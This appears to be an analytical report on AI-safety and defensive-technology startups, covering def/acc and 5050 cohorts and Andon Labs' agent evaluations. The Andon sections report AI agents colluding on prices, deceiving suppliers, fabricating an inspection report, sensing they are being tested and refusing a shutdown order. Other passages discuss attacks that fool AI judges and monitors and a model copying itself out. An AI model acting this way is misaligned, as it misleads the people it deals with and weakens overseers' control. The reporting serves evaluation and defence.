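ChronosDx makes a chip that detects tiny amounts of biological molecules using organic semiconductors, carbon-based materials that conduct electricity. One founder, Ella Mi, is a cancer doctor who has researched early detection at Oxford. The other, James Tyrrell, studied a related kind of transistor for his doctorate at Imperial College London, according to Science Entrepreneur Club's *ChronosDx innovation towards precision disease diagnosis and drug development*.

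ChronosDx claims "attomolar" sensitivity. One attomole per litre is about 600 molecules in a millilitre of fluid, so the chip could in principle find signs of disease very early. The company also says its chip is 100,000 times better than the best existing antibody test and gives a result in under 20 minutes, at a fraction of the cost. A cheap test that good would be extremely valuable in a pandemic.

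But ChronosDx is aiming at cancer. HAX's *Chronos DX* lists its first markets as laboratory tests for cancer drugs and blood tests for early tumours. The company expects to measure molecules including proteins, DNA fragments and small RNAs, and SOSV's *Chronos DX* lists the same ones. Neither profile mentions infectious disease. By the demo day, the company had two government grants, though it did not give their size, and was running pilots with laboratories and diagnostics companies.

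A test for a new virus would need molecules that bind to the virus, trials on patients, approval from regulators and a buyer willing to pay for it between epidemics. The chip might help with the first of these, but ChronosDx has announced no plans for the others.

### Four candidates side by side

| Company | Kind | Threat | Buyers | Known funding | Latest dated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelmGuard | Cyber defence and compliance, with AI security planned | Weak safeguards in companies and their suppliers | Banks, insurers and other regulated firms | $7.3 million | Expanding in the US, September 2026 |
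| Parakeet Security | AI security | Attacks on voice agents | AI laboratories and large companies | Amount not public | Six pilots, April 2025 |
| Mutable Tactics | Military defence | Hostile drones and jammed communications | Armed forces | $2.1 million | Testing planned with two governments, March 2026 |
| ChronosDx | Medical diagnostics | Cancer | Laboratories and diagnostics companies | Two grants, amounts not public | Pilots, April 2025 |

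None of the four is an AI safety company. HelmGuard and Parakeet protect organisations from attackers and lapses, Mutable Tactics sells to armies, and ChronosDx would count as defensive technology in Buterin's sense only if it shifted its focus to pathogens.

A guide that people in AI safety maintain for would-be founders predicted much of this when the programme was new. It warned that a def/acc cohort would produce a wide variety of startups, some of which might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic software. It said such products generally wouldn't increase the risk of human extinction but might not reduce it either. Mutable Tactics and ChronosDx are close to these two examples. An early cancer test may save many lives, but the warning matters to a founder or donor who values the programme specifically for reducing extreme risks from AI.

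Clifford has never defined the theme that narrowly. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange quotes him as interpreting def/acc "very broadly", to mean "building the infrastructure for the future where our values win". By that standard, even Callosum, which was also at the April demo day, might qualify. It makes software that spreads AI work across chips from different manufacturers. Its founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, met as doctoral students at Cambridge. Entrepreneurs First lists the company as founded in 2024, again without naming a cohort.

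Callosum could make Britain less dependent on American technology companies, and the government has funded some of its research with that aim (Fortune, 2026). The state's new AI investment fund also chose Callosum for its first investment (Sovereign AI, *Our first investment*, 2026). But the product makes AI faster and cheaper for everyone, including people who would misuse it. It would fail Buterin's test, since cheaper computing favours neither protection nor harm.

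Investors were far more interested in Callosum than in the four candidates. It raised $100 million in August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Callosum Raises $100 Million Seed Funding To Build Heterogeneous AI Compute Platform*. That is more than ten times the combined rounds of HelmGuard and Mutable Tactics. A founder at that demo day would have noticed the difference, but one company can't establish what investors prefer in general.

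### Which of Clifford's questions found a company

The first question, how a world full of AI agents could go well, attracted the most work. Parakeet protects such agents, and HelmGuard aims to supervise them. Both focus on agents that a company has chosen to use, and neither offers a way to deal with agents that belong to somebody else or with the combined effects of billions of agents.

His second question was about helping governments defend against terrorists and others with stronger means of cyberattack. HelmGuard works on cyber risk but sells to regulated companies, and Mutable Tactics works with governments, but on drones. None of the companies helps governments defend against cyberattacks.

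None of the 24 was trying to preserve a shared sense of reality. Parakeet's founders have the expertise to detect fake voices but chose a different product. Their choice makes commercial sense, because a company whose voice agent gives away customer data can measure the cost and has a budget for security. When a false recording misleads a million voters, the harm is spread among people who aren't looking to buy a product.

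None of the companies directly answered the question about people's control over their own lives, either. InteractionLabs works in the area where that question is most pressing, AI companions for children. It reported 5,000 conversations, 50 paying customers and a faster response than ChatGPT's voice mode, but did not report how the companions affect children.

ChronosDx comes closest to working on pandemics. Two other companies, A51 and Crane Biosciences, work on RNA medicines, a technology related to some Covid-19 vaccines, but they focus on complex diseases and delivery to the brain. Moulange, who writes about biological defence, explains why general progress in biology isn't enough. When a tool helps both vaccine designers and pathogen designers, the attacker still has an advantage because a pathogen spreads by itself and is cheaper to make. He prefers technologies that help only the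 defender, such as methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. A sensitive detector would also help only the defender if it were used to detect pathogens.

These gaps don't prove that nobody in the cohort tried. A team working on misinformation or AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may have failed to win investment after 12 weeks and so missed the demo day. A company later in the alphabet could also have belonged to the cohort. One candidate is Sefira AI, which was building filters against attacks on generative AI applications and had a founder who started an effective altruism club as a student. Entrepreneurs First records that it began there in 2024. But both founders came through French or Swiss universities, and Entrepreneurs First was running a Paris programme at the time, so Sefira may have come from that programme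 instead.

Watertight AI, the clearest AI safety company to appear at one of the firm's demo days, came later, through the general programme. It tests the safety of agents that act without a human checking each step. The general programme can evidently produce such a company, which weakens the case that a special track is necessary. Entrepreneurs First reported that Watertight AI's first pilot was with Anthropic, which suggests that the customers for AI safety might be laboratories that build agents and already worry about them.

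### Revenue, pilots and risk

Fourteen of the 24 companies at the April 2025 demo day used their few lines to investors to give a figure for sales they had made or hoped to make. Some of these figures are much firmer than others. Pyto, which sells voice AI to sales teams, reported $375,000 in annual recurring revenue, which customers were already committed to paying. Bubble Robotics had $3.8 million in letters of intent, in which a customer says it expects to buy but usually isn't obliged to. Asterix Health reported £45,000 in pilots and a "pipeline" of £12 million, meaning sales it was still pursuing.

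No company reported reducing a large risk. HelmGuard did not say how many attacks it prevented or weaknesses it fixed, and Parakeet did not say how often its software stopped an attack that would otherwise have worked. Mutable Tactics has the best evidence, because it won a contest in which someone outside the company judged it against competitors. But it described the win by the number of teams it beat and the size of the market, not by how many drones it stopped.

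Most of these companies were only a few months old, so it would be unfair to expect much more from them, but even a short description has room for results. At the later demo day, a mining company called Material Difference reported that it had cut customers' drilling by 58% in two pilots. A security company could similarly report, for example, that testers broke into a voice agent in 40 of 100 attempts before its product was installed and in five of 100 afterwards.

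Moulange would like to see such measurements, including randomised trials in which some defenders get a new tool and others don't. He complains that people announce a tool as a defence before anyone has checked that defenders need it, can use it easily or do better with it. He thinks businesses are more likely than academics to get this right, because customers start paying only when a product is useful to them. Pilots and revenue are therefore some evidence that a defence has reached its users, but weaker evidence when the customer is also buying something else. A bank that saves thousands of hours on compliance has good reason to renew its HelmGuard contract even if the bank is no harder to attack than before.

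## The AI track of Fifty Years' 5050 programme

A year after Clifford's cohort began, the San Francisco venture firm Fifty Years asked for AI safety companies much more directly. The firm runs 5050, a free programme that teaches scientists and engineers to start companies. In autumn 2025 it opened an AI track in the United States and Britain and published descriptions of five products it wanted somebody to build.

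Ela Madej and Seth Bannon, both Y Combinator alumni, started Fifty Years in 2016. The firm looks for startups that could make a great deal of money and solve a major world problem. Earlier alumni of its 5050 programme mostly founded companies in biology, energy and hardware, including a DNA sequencing service and a maker of autonomous cargo sailboats.

Bannon explained the thinking behind 5050 to Nugent (2025), in *The deeptech company builder with a 'flavour of YC'*. Investors used to license inventions from universities or recruit a professor as a part-time cofounder. Bannon thinks companies do better when the person who made the technology work runs them, and that person is often a doctoral student or postdoc who has never considered doing so. He estimates that 5% of British scientists with an innovation think about founding a startup and says the figure should be 100%. That seems far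 too high for AI safety, where a new way to detect deception in AI models may do the most good if its inventor publishes it and every laboratory copies it.

### Four hours a week

Applications for the AI track closed on 14 September 2025. The American cohort ran from late September to December, and the British cohort from October to December. Participants did not need an idea for a company and could keep their jobs or continue their doctorates. Fifty Years asked for three to four hours a week for workshops and office hours, plus a kickoff weekend and a three-day camp. It advertised the track as 13 weeks long, although its answers to applicants' questions still gave the usual 5050 length of 16 weeks.

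The programme takes four hours a week for 13 weeks, or 52 hours in total, far less than a full-time accelerator. But a safety researcher with a good job is more likely to give up some evenings than to resign for a company that doesn't exist yet. Niccolo Cymbalist, who went through an earlier cohort, put his chance of starting a company beforehand at about 10%, but he and his cofounder left Tesla within weeks.

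The mentors included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now focuses on safety, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax. Others had different backgrounds. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, had led the US government's $52 billion semiconductor programme.

Fifty Years justified the track by arguing that market forces reward companies for releasing models quickly, so safety falls behind. It then asked participants to look for "civilization-scale problems that are good business opportunities", which is compatible with that argument only where safety is profitable. The topics it wanted ranged from alignment tools and biosecurity to regulatory compliance, and it also welcomed ideas "far outside this list".

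### Public money from ARIA

British taxpayers pay for part of 5050. In May 2024 ARIA, the research agency that Clifford then chaired, invited organisations to become "Activation Partners", which would help researchers in its chosen fields turn their work into companies or other institutions. Almost 200 applied, and ARIA announced nine that October, according to *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026). One selection principle was evidence that the work was unlikely to happen without ARIA.

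Bannon told Nugent that ARIA had approached Fifty Years and persuaded the firm to come to Britain. Steph Avraamides, who leads 5050 there, says ARIA let the firm launch in Britain about five years earlier than it otherwise could have. By her account, ARIA brought forward a programme that might have come anyway. Five years is a very long time in AI, though starting that much earlier may make only a modest difference for a company that recycles clothes.

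The AI safety track "formed around" Safeguarded AI, one of ARIA's research programmes, according to ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, and by May 2026 it was focusing on cyber defence. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to use AI to write software together with computer-checkable mathematical proofs of its security. Such a proof might show that a program never reveals a secret key, under certain assumptions about the attacker.

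None of the five products that Fifty Years requested depends on proofs of this kind. The track seems to have been linked to the research programme mostly by a shared subject and access to people. ARIA says the mentors included co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

### Five requests for startups

Fifty Years posted *Fifty Years Requests for Startups* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post is dated 15 September, a day after applications for the autumn track closed, but readers could sign up for the next cohort, in March 2026.

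Clifford had given founders broad questions, whereas Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes products, usually with a business model and a first step. It does not discuss whether the products would also speed up AI, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on the descriptions.

| Product | Likely buyers | Harm addressed | Help to AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of groups of AI agents | Companies that run many agents | Agents that go wrong unnoticed | Large, through better coordination and lower costs |
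| Interpretability tools | Developers, banks, hospitals, utilities and armed forces | Behaviour that nobody can explain or correct | Moderate, through cheaper customisation |
| High-security hosting of model weights | AI laboratories | Theft and misuse of models | Small, through less time lost to security |
| Controlled outside access to models | AI laboratories | Dangerous faults that a laboratory misses | Small, through earlier discovery of faults |
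| Mental-health evaluations | AI laboratories and chatbot platforms | Chatbots that make distressed people worse | Very small |

The product for groups of agents has the least clear connection to safety. "Scalable oversight" normally means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check. Fifty Years extends the term to managing the information each agent has and controlling computing costs. A company that did only these two things would find customers easily, but it would mainly lead businesses to run more agents.

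The suggested first experiment is closer to real oversight. One model attacks another, for instance by trying to persuade it to take a harmful action, the second defends itself, and a third judges the result. Developers then use the results to train models that resist attacks without refusing harmless requests. Fifty Years proposes trying this on several families of openly available models, in biomedicine, cybersecurity and finance. The judge is the weak point, because an attack that deceives both the defender and the judge looks like a successful defence.

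As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers can find patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic publicly demonstrated this in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the San Francisco bridge. Fifty Years wants a company to make adjusting these patterns as easy as ordinary fine-tuning. The company's tools would find the patterns, estimate which of them most influenced an answer, and change them by a predictable amount.

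A bank could use such tools to find and suppress its loan model's reliance on a proxy for race. But someone else could use them to suppress a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The supplier would have to decide which changes to sell, and it would have little control once customers could run the tools on their own copies of a model.

Controlled access is meant for independent researchers. A laboratory that lets outsiders test its model risks a rival training a cheaper model on the answers. The rival can learn even more from logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. Fifty Years proposes that most users see only text, while vetted researchers see more. The service would limit the number of queries, give each customer's answers a distinctive watermark, and add small random variations.

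These protections make research harder. Measuring how often a model deceives people may take thousands of queries, and random variation can hide small differences between two versions. Funding is a bigger problem. Fifty Years expects laboratories to share the costs and become more transparent, but they have little commercial reason to pay for their critics' access. The firm also suggests that the startup could sell evaluations itself, but it would then be paid by the same few companies whose models it evaluated.

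Laboratories have a stronger motive to buy the mental-health tests, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The startup would begin with real conversations and expand them into many scenarios. Human raters and software would look for excessive agreeableness, unjustified medical claims, false certainty and failures to refer someone for help. Although this work has little to do with human extinction, a chatbot that has learned to please people when it should help them is a small, existing example of the alignment problem, and researchers can measure it.

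### Protecting a model's weights

The best developed of the five ideas is "Fort Knox for Models", a service that would protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies a leading model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where its maker can't monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Fifty Years wants a service that reaches RAND security Level 5 or better and gives customers an easy way to reach Levels 3 and 4. Each of these levels, which RAND published in 2024, describes the strongest kind of attacker that a laboratory's security would probably stop.

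| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest insider | 10 professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber force on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Suppose a thief steals a researcher's password. If the researcher's account can open the file of weights, the thief can simply copy it. Under the design that Fifty Years sketches, the weights would stay inside secure hardware. Such a system usually works like this:

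1. A secure chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software running on it and signs the fingerprint.
2. A separate server checks the fingerprint against the approved version. If they match, it releases the key to the encrypted weights.
3. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even the machine's administrators can't read.
4. The researcher sends a request through an interface, which checks whether this person may run this kind of experiment.
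5. The interface returns the model's answer. AI agents watch the traffic and block anything suspicious.

The thief can now put questions to the model but can't download it. A cap on data leaving the system would help further. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. If the interface lets out at most a gigabyte a day, a thief who found a way to hide pieces of the weights in the answers would need 1,000 days to get them all. The same cap would slow a model that tried to copy itself to another computer, so this AI security product would also serve AI safety.

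These measures might stop a gang, but a state could bribe the person who approves the software, tamper with the chips before delivery, or exploit a chip flaw that only its own specialists know about. A small startup can't inspect the whole chip supply chain. Its customers would also struggle to confirm that it had reached Level 5, because nobody can stage a realistic billion-dollar attack as a test. An attacker may also be able to fool the monitoring agents. Safeguarded AI could help with one part of the problem, because a program that checks researchers' requests is the kind of security-critical component for which ARIA wants machine-checked proofs.

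Startups also have a commercial reason to aim for the lower levels. Few organisations own weights that a government would spend $1 billion to steal, and those that do can hire large security teams. Many more companies have something to protect from criminals. Tinfoil, a startup in Y Combinator's directory, uses similar secure hardware to keep customers' data private when they use AI. It can sell to any business with confidential documents, whereas "Fort Knox" would begin with a handful of laboratories as customers.

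Fifty Years wants the service to protect model weights "without productivity penalties", which could let laboratories develop models faster than they would under slow, clumsy security. But preventing theft also slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a stolen model gives the thief years of somebody else's work. The second effect is probably larger, though Buterin would worry about leaving the strongest models with a few well-guarded companies.

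### Twenty-six British companies

ARIA reports that the first two British cohorts of 5050 took in 86 scientists and engineers, who founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.75 million. The AI track's dates place it in the second cohort. The totals cover every field, including robotics, synthetic biology and immunology, and ARIA does not say how many of the companies work on AI safety.

The average 5050 company had raised just under £300,000. One researcher in manufacturing, who had doubted that the idea could attract venture funding, raised £1.5 million. Without that company, the average falls to about £250,000. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team writing provably secure software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A safety startup with the right skills could therefore get about ten times as much from ARIA's research budget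 as the average 5050 company had raised.

These figures are also early. Shah gave almost the same totals on 17 February 2026, about two months after the AI track ended. They are well below the pace needed to meet Fifty Years' target of 600 scientists and 150 companies by 2028. With two 43-person cohorts a year, Fifty Years would train 344 people by the end of 2028.

The worldwide figures are even less informative about the track. Fifty Years already counted 340 alumni and 78 companies when it was taking applications for the track, so none of those companies can have come out of it. The track's page named 12 of them, none of which works on AI safety. Fifty Years also advertised a 95% success rate in raising seed money, without saying whether this included alumni who never tried.

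David Hyland, the only participant ARIA quotes in its account of the AI track, joined while finishing a doctorate on multi-agent AI systems. He says 5050 filled gaps in his knowledge of markets, customers and investors, and changed how he thinks about turning safety research into companies. ARIA describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and the University of Oxford's page *David Hyland* lists him as a research associate. He may yet start a company, but staying in research would also be a reasonable result for a programme that promises to help people decide whether founding is right for them.

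No company seems to have been publicly identified with the AI track. Christina Last, chief executive of TipplyAI, is an alumna of 5050 and spoke at PRIMED's *Edinburgh ARIA x 5050 Roadshow*, but the organisers did not say which track she took. The "AI" in TipplyAI's name does not show whether the company works on safety.

The track may have lasted one season. In February 2026, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department shared a call for the spring programme that was open to scientists and engineers in general and did not mention AI (UW ECE, 2026). Imperial College London's *5050 Company Creation Programme for Researchers*, a later call for a September–December cohort, did not mention AI either. Fifty Years does not appear to have published separate results for AI founders in the March 2026 cohort or the one that followed. It has not announced an end to the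 track, and safety researchers can still apply to 5050.

### What Fifty Years gets out of it

Fifty Years charges participants nothing and, unlike Entrepreneurs First, takes no shares. A founder may still have to give shares to a university if the company uses research done there, and 5050 teaches founders how to negotiate. Nugent cites a 2024 report that found the median British university took 20.2% of a new spinout.

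Without a contract, participants are free to decide that their idea should not become a company. They can publish it, take it to a laboratory or start a charity, and owe the firm nothing. This freedom is an advantage in AI safety, but the workshops on fundraising, customers and finding a market encourage participants to start companies. Bannon says many researchers "don't initially see their work as venture-scale" and that progress can be very quick once they do, though some of them are right that their work is not venture-scale.

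The firm also has a demanding standard for products. F4 Fund's *Fifty Years*, a profile by another investor, describes a "Mr Burns test", presumably named after the miserly tycoon in *The Simpsons*. A product passes if a completely selfish person would buy it because it is the best, cheapest or most convenient option. Protection for model weights does well on this test because theft hurts the laboratory that pays for it. Controlled access for outside researchers would struggle unless governments or customers demanded it, and Buterin's chip for pausing AI hardware fails.

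Fifty Years can invest after the programme, when its partners have watched the participants work for 13 weeks. F4 Fund puts the firm's typical investment at $250,000 to $2 million. Unlike the founders in Clifford's cohort, a 5050 founder has not agreed terms in advance and can take a better offer. But if Fifty Years does not invest, other investors may ask why the firm that knew the founder best declined. Fifty Years says it wants to help companies start whether or not it backs them, which should make a refusal less damaging.

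ARIA accepted this arrangement from the beginning. Its *Activation Partners RFP* (2024) suggested that partners might, for example, bring their own capital into ARIA's research fields. Public money therefore helps an American venture firm find British companies to invest in, and in exchange Britain gets training for founders and perhaps more startups.

Fifty Years has backed both AI safety work and companies that make AI more efficient or capable. F4 Fund reports that in January 2026 the firm invested in Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. That month Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and would sell software for monitoring AI agents. This software is close to the first of the five requests, but Apollo was an established research group and did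 not need 5050 to get started. Fifty Years also led a $4 million round in Wafer, which uses AI to make AI infrastructure more efficient, and backed Vercept, whose co-founder Ross Girshick was a mentor on the AI track. Anthropic bought Vercept in February 2026 to make its models better at operating computers.

F4 Fund lists Anthropic among Fifty Years' investments. Anthropic is an obvious customer for at least three of the five requested products, so an introduction from Fifty Years could be very valuable to a founder. The investment is less comfortable for a founder who wants to publish independent tests that might embarrass Anthropic, because they would be discussing the plan every week with one of its shareholders.

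## Andon Labs, a safety company that went through Y Combinator

Andon Labs turned to AI safety after getting into Y Combinator's general Winter 2024 batch. Y Combinator had no AI safety track, and the founders found their market by meeting a customer, without a list of requested products like the one Fifty Years published.

### From Vectorview to evaluations

Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company in 2023 as Vectorview. Axel Backlund later joined as a co-founder, and Fröberg stepped down as chief executive but kept his shares, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Petersson now runs the company and Backlund is its chief technology officer. The two met in high school and hoped to start a company together after university. Vectorview's old address in Y Combinator's directory now leads to the Andon Labs entry.

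Petersson described the change of direction in a January 2025 essay, *AI Safety as a YC Startup*. He had entered Y Combinator straight from college, and the first idea didn't work. Three weeks after the pivot, the company had revenue from something new, which made it easy to raise money. The founders still had no definite product, but they had what Petersson calls "a really cool customer we could build stuff for". People in the AI safety community had made the introductions, and the Y Combinator community later brought in the second big customer.

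Andon's first customer was probably Anthropic. *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of an interview with the founders, traces their evaluation work to "dangerous capability evaluations" for Anthropic. These test whether a model could do something harmful, such as disable a safeguard or run a large phishing campaign. By 2025 Andon had a website, *Explore our Agent Evals for Safety*, where customers could try its tests by hand, connect their own AI agents to them or ask for a custom test.

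Y Combinator gave the founders money, time and a useful network, but the safety problem they worked on and their first buyer came from outside the program. Petersson already expected AI to transform society within a few years. A founder without that belief, or without friends in AI safety, might have switched to sales software.

### Startup advice for a market with few customers

Petersson considers the community Y Combinator's greatest strength, since most of the accelerator's advice is public. He finds that its slogans are everywhere in San Francisco but rare in AI safety circles, and in his essay he examines how well they apply to AI safety.

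"Make something people want" is the hardest slogan to follow. Founders normally launch an early version and see whether anyone uses it. But Petersson thinks the worst dangers will come from future AI systems, so customers can't yet tell whether a product protects them. If a company sells an alarm for AI systems that try to escape human control, a year without alarms might mean no system tried, or that the alarm doesn't work. He advises founders to be creative about launching early and to stay ready to change their plans. This makes another slogan, "Do things that don't scale", especially useful. Building custom tests for one laboratory is slow, but it costs less than building a standard product when customers may turn out to want something else.

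"Love your customer" is much easier. Andon sells mainly to researchers, and Petersson says he would happily have a beer with most of them. Having similar interests also helps him understand what they want. But the public may want different tests from a laboratory's researchers, and only the researchers meet with Andon.

Y Combinator also teaches that 100 passionate users are better than a million average ones. Petersson notes that this assumes a company can later find many more users like the first 100. Few organisations build the most capable models or test them for governments, and academic researchers are numerous but have little money. He responds with another piece of Y Combinator advice, "charge more". He argues that customers who really want a product will try to negotiate before they leave, and that a safety startup often has so little competition that they have no alternative.

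Selling to a few laboratories can sustain a small company, but it is a doubtful way to build a large one. To reach $100 million in annual revenue, a company with ten customers needs $10 million from each, while one with 10,000 customers needs only $10,000 from each. A laboratory could hire its own evaluation team for $10 million a year, or it could use someone else's test. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for AI-run vending businesses, lists five other recent tests in which AI models run shops. Andon had a team of about ten in 2026, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*.

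Petersson expects the safety market to grow and thinks venture capital exists to make such long-term bets, but he says founders without a passion for safety can probably find ideas with better chances of success. He recommends startups over jobs at AI laboratories mainly because he thinks a founder is more likely to build something nobody else would have built.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

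Andon's best-known product is Vending-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can stay coherent over long periods by having it run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, so a model that fails after months of simulated trading has probably lost track of what it was doing. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that performance often got worse over long runs.

The test also grew out of Andon's work on dangerous capabilities. An AI system that can run a business can make money without human help, and one with bad goals could use that money to pursue them. Backlund and Petersson acknowledged in the paper that these skills have both good and harmful uses.

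The current version, which Andon released in 2025, works like this:

1. The model receives $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can.
2. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email and pays for stock. Some suppliers cheat, deliver late or go out of business.
3. It fills the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a daily fee. Customers may demand refunds.
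4. Its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over several runs.

When Andon began building the test in late 2024, models could barely carry out several actions in a row. One version of Claude decided that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company. The table below combines scores from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

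| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's result. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that.

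A model's balance measures its business skill, while the way it earned the money provides evidence about its safety. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson said that Andon tries to make the setting realistic and give models a reason to misbehave, without pushing them into it. Some models formed price cartels, and one considered withholding a $3.50 refund. In September 2026, Andon tested three new models. None colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

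None of this lowers a model's score, so a developer who trained a model only to reach a higher balance could end up teaching it to cheat suppliers. The test is much more useful for safety when people read the records as well as the ranking.

Realism is also a problem. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the strongest models available in November 2026, but it finished twelfth. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, relayed Andon's explanation that the model knew it was in a test and remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, suspected that its trading partners were fake, and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. A model that knows its suppliers are imaginary may behave better or worse with real ones.

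Anthropic and Google use Vending-Bench at every major model release, according to *Andon Labs x BASIS*, a recruiting event notice from Andon Labs and BASIS. AI laboratories are Andon's main customers, so the company publicly ranks its customers' products. It did, however, publish a poor result for Anthropic's new model.

### Vending machines in real offices

Andon began testing models on real customers in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month (VendingMarketWatch, *Can AI run a successful vending business*, 2025). By August, Andon had seven machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. AI agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices. Andon's staff refilled the machines and helped with orders for a fee.

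The agents ran their businesses badly, and none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* describes one agent that held a "happy hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own count, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost $493,345, and it cancelled the orders after a customer asked about its finances.

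Some of the failures mattered more for safety. An agent built on GPT-5 insisted it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented technical details when Backlund challenged it. Another agent made up a safety inspection report for its machine, with a date and findings. Most of these lies seemed intended to please the person asking. Andon saw no agent refuse to be shut down or try to gather sensitive information about customers.

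Anthropic and Andon later gave the agent in Anthropic's office an AI boss. Discounts fell by about 80% and the business began to make money, but Anthropic was not sure that the boss was the reason. The boss had refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, and it also tripled the number of refunds.

Andon said that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. But this depended on the customers, and reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked another of the machines into giving away its entire stock. In June 2026 Petersson told a conference of executives that he didn't think humans could do much better than the machine at Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This is hard to reconcile with Andon's estimate that a good human strategy would earn four times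 as much as the best model in the simulation, although an office machine may offer less room for improvement.

About 25 Fortune journalists tried out another Andon agent before the conference. It refused to buy firearms and was not deceived by a forged letter on hotel stationery. It also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. When a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human, it refused. That would be alarming if the agent's owner had given the instruction, but an owner would want the agent to refuse a prankster.

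### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon moved on to businesses with human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a company card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon instructed Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and opening hours and hired the staff.

By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and had to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone. Luna misinterpreted the order as a request for a lollipop. A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI had a checklist.

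Luna's first dismissal of an employee, in August, attracted a lot of attention. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action for months, because it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon's staff then told it to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The most useful evidence is from the months before anyone stepped in, when Luna was managing by itself, because its later actions were partly a response to a strong hint.

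Andon employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so nobody's income depends on Luna alone. People outside the company have no such protection from its agents' mistakes. At Andon's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes, and it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues that this wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a person to check any message that affects outsiders. That would be a small burden for Andon, but the company would then learn less about what an unsupervised agent does.

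### Businesses without humans in the loop

In Y Combinator's directory, Andon now describes its purpose as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". A human in the loop is a person who approves an AI system's actions before they take effect. Andon calls the safety this provides "a mirage" and says it is building the "Safe Autonomous Organization", a business that runs itself safely. In its pitch to recruits on Y Combinator's site, Andon predicts that by 2027 the only software AI models will need is the protocols that keep them aligned and under control.

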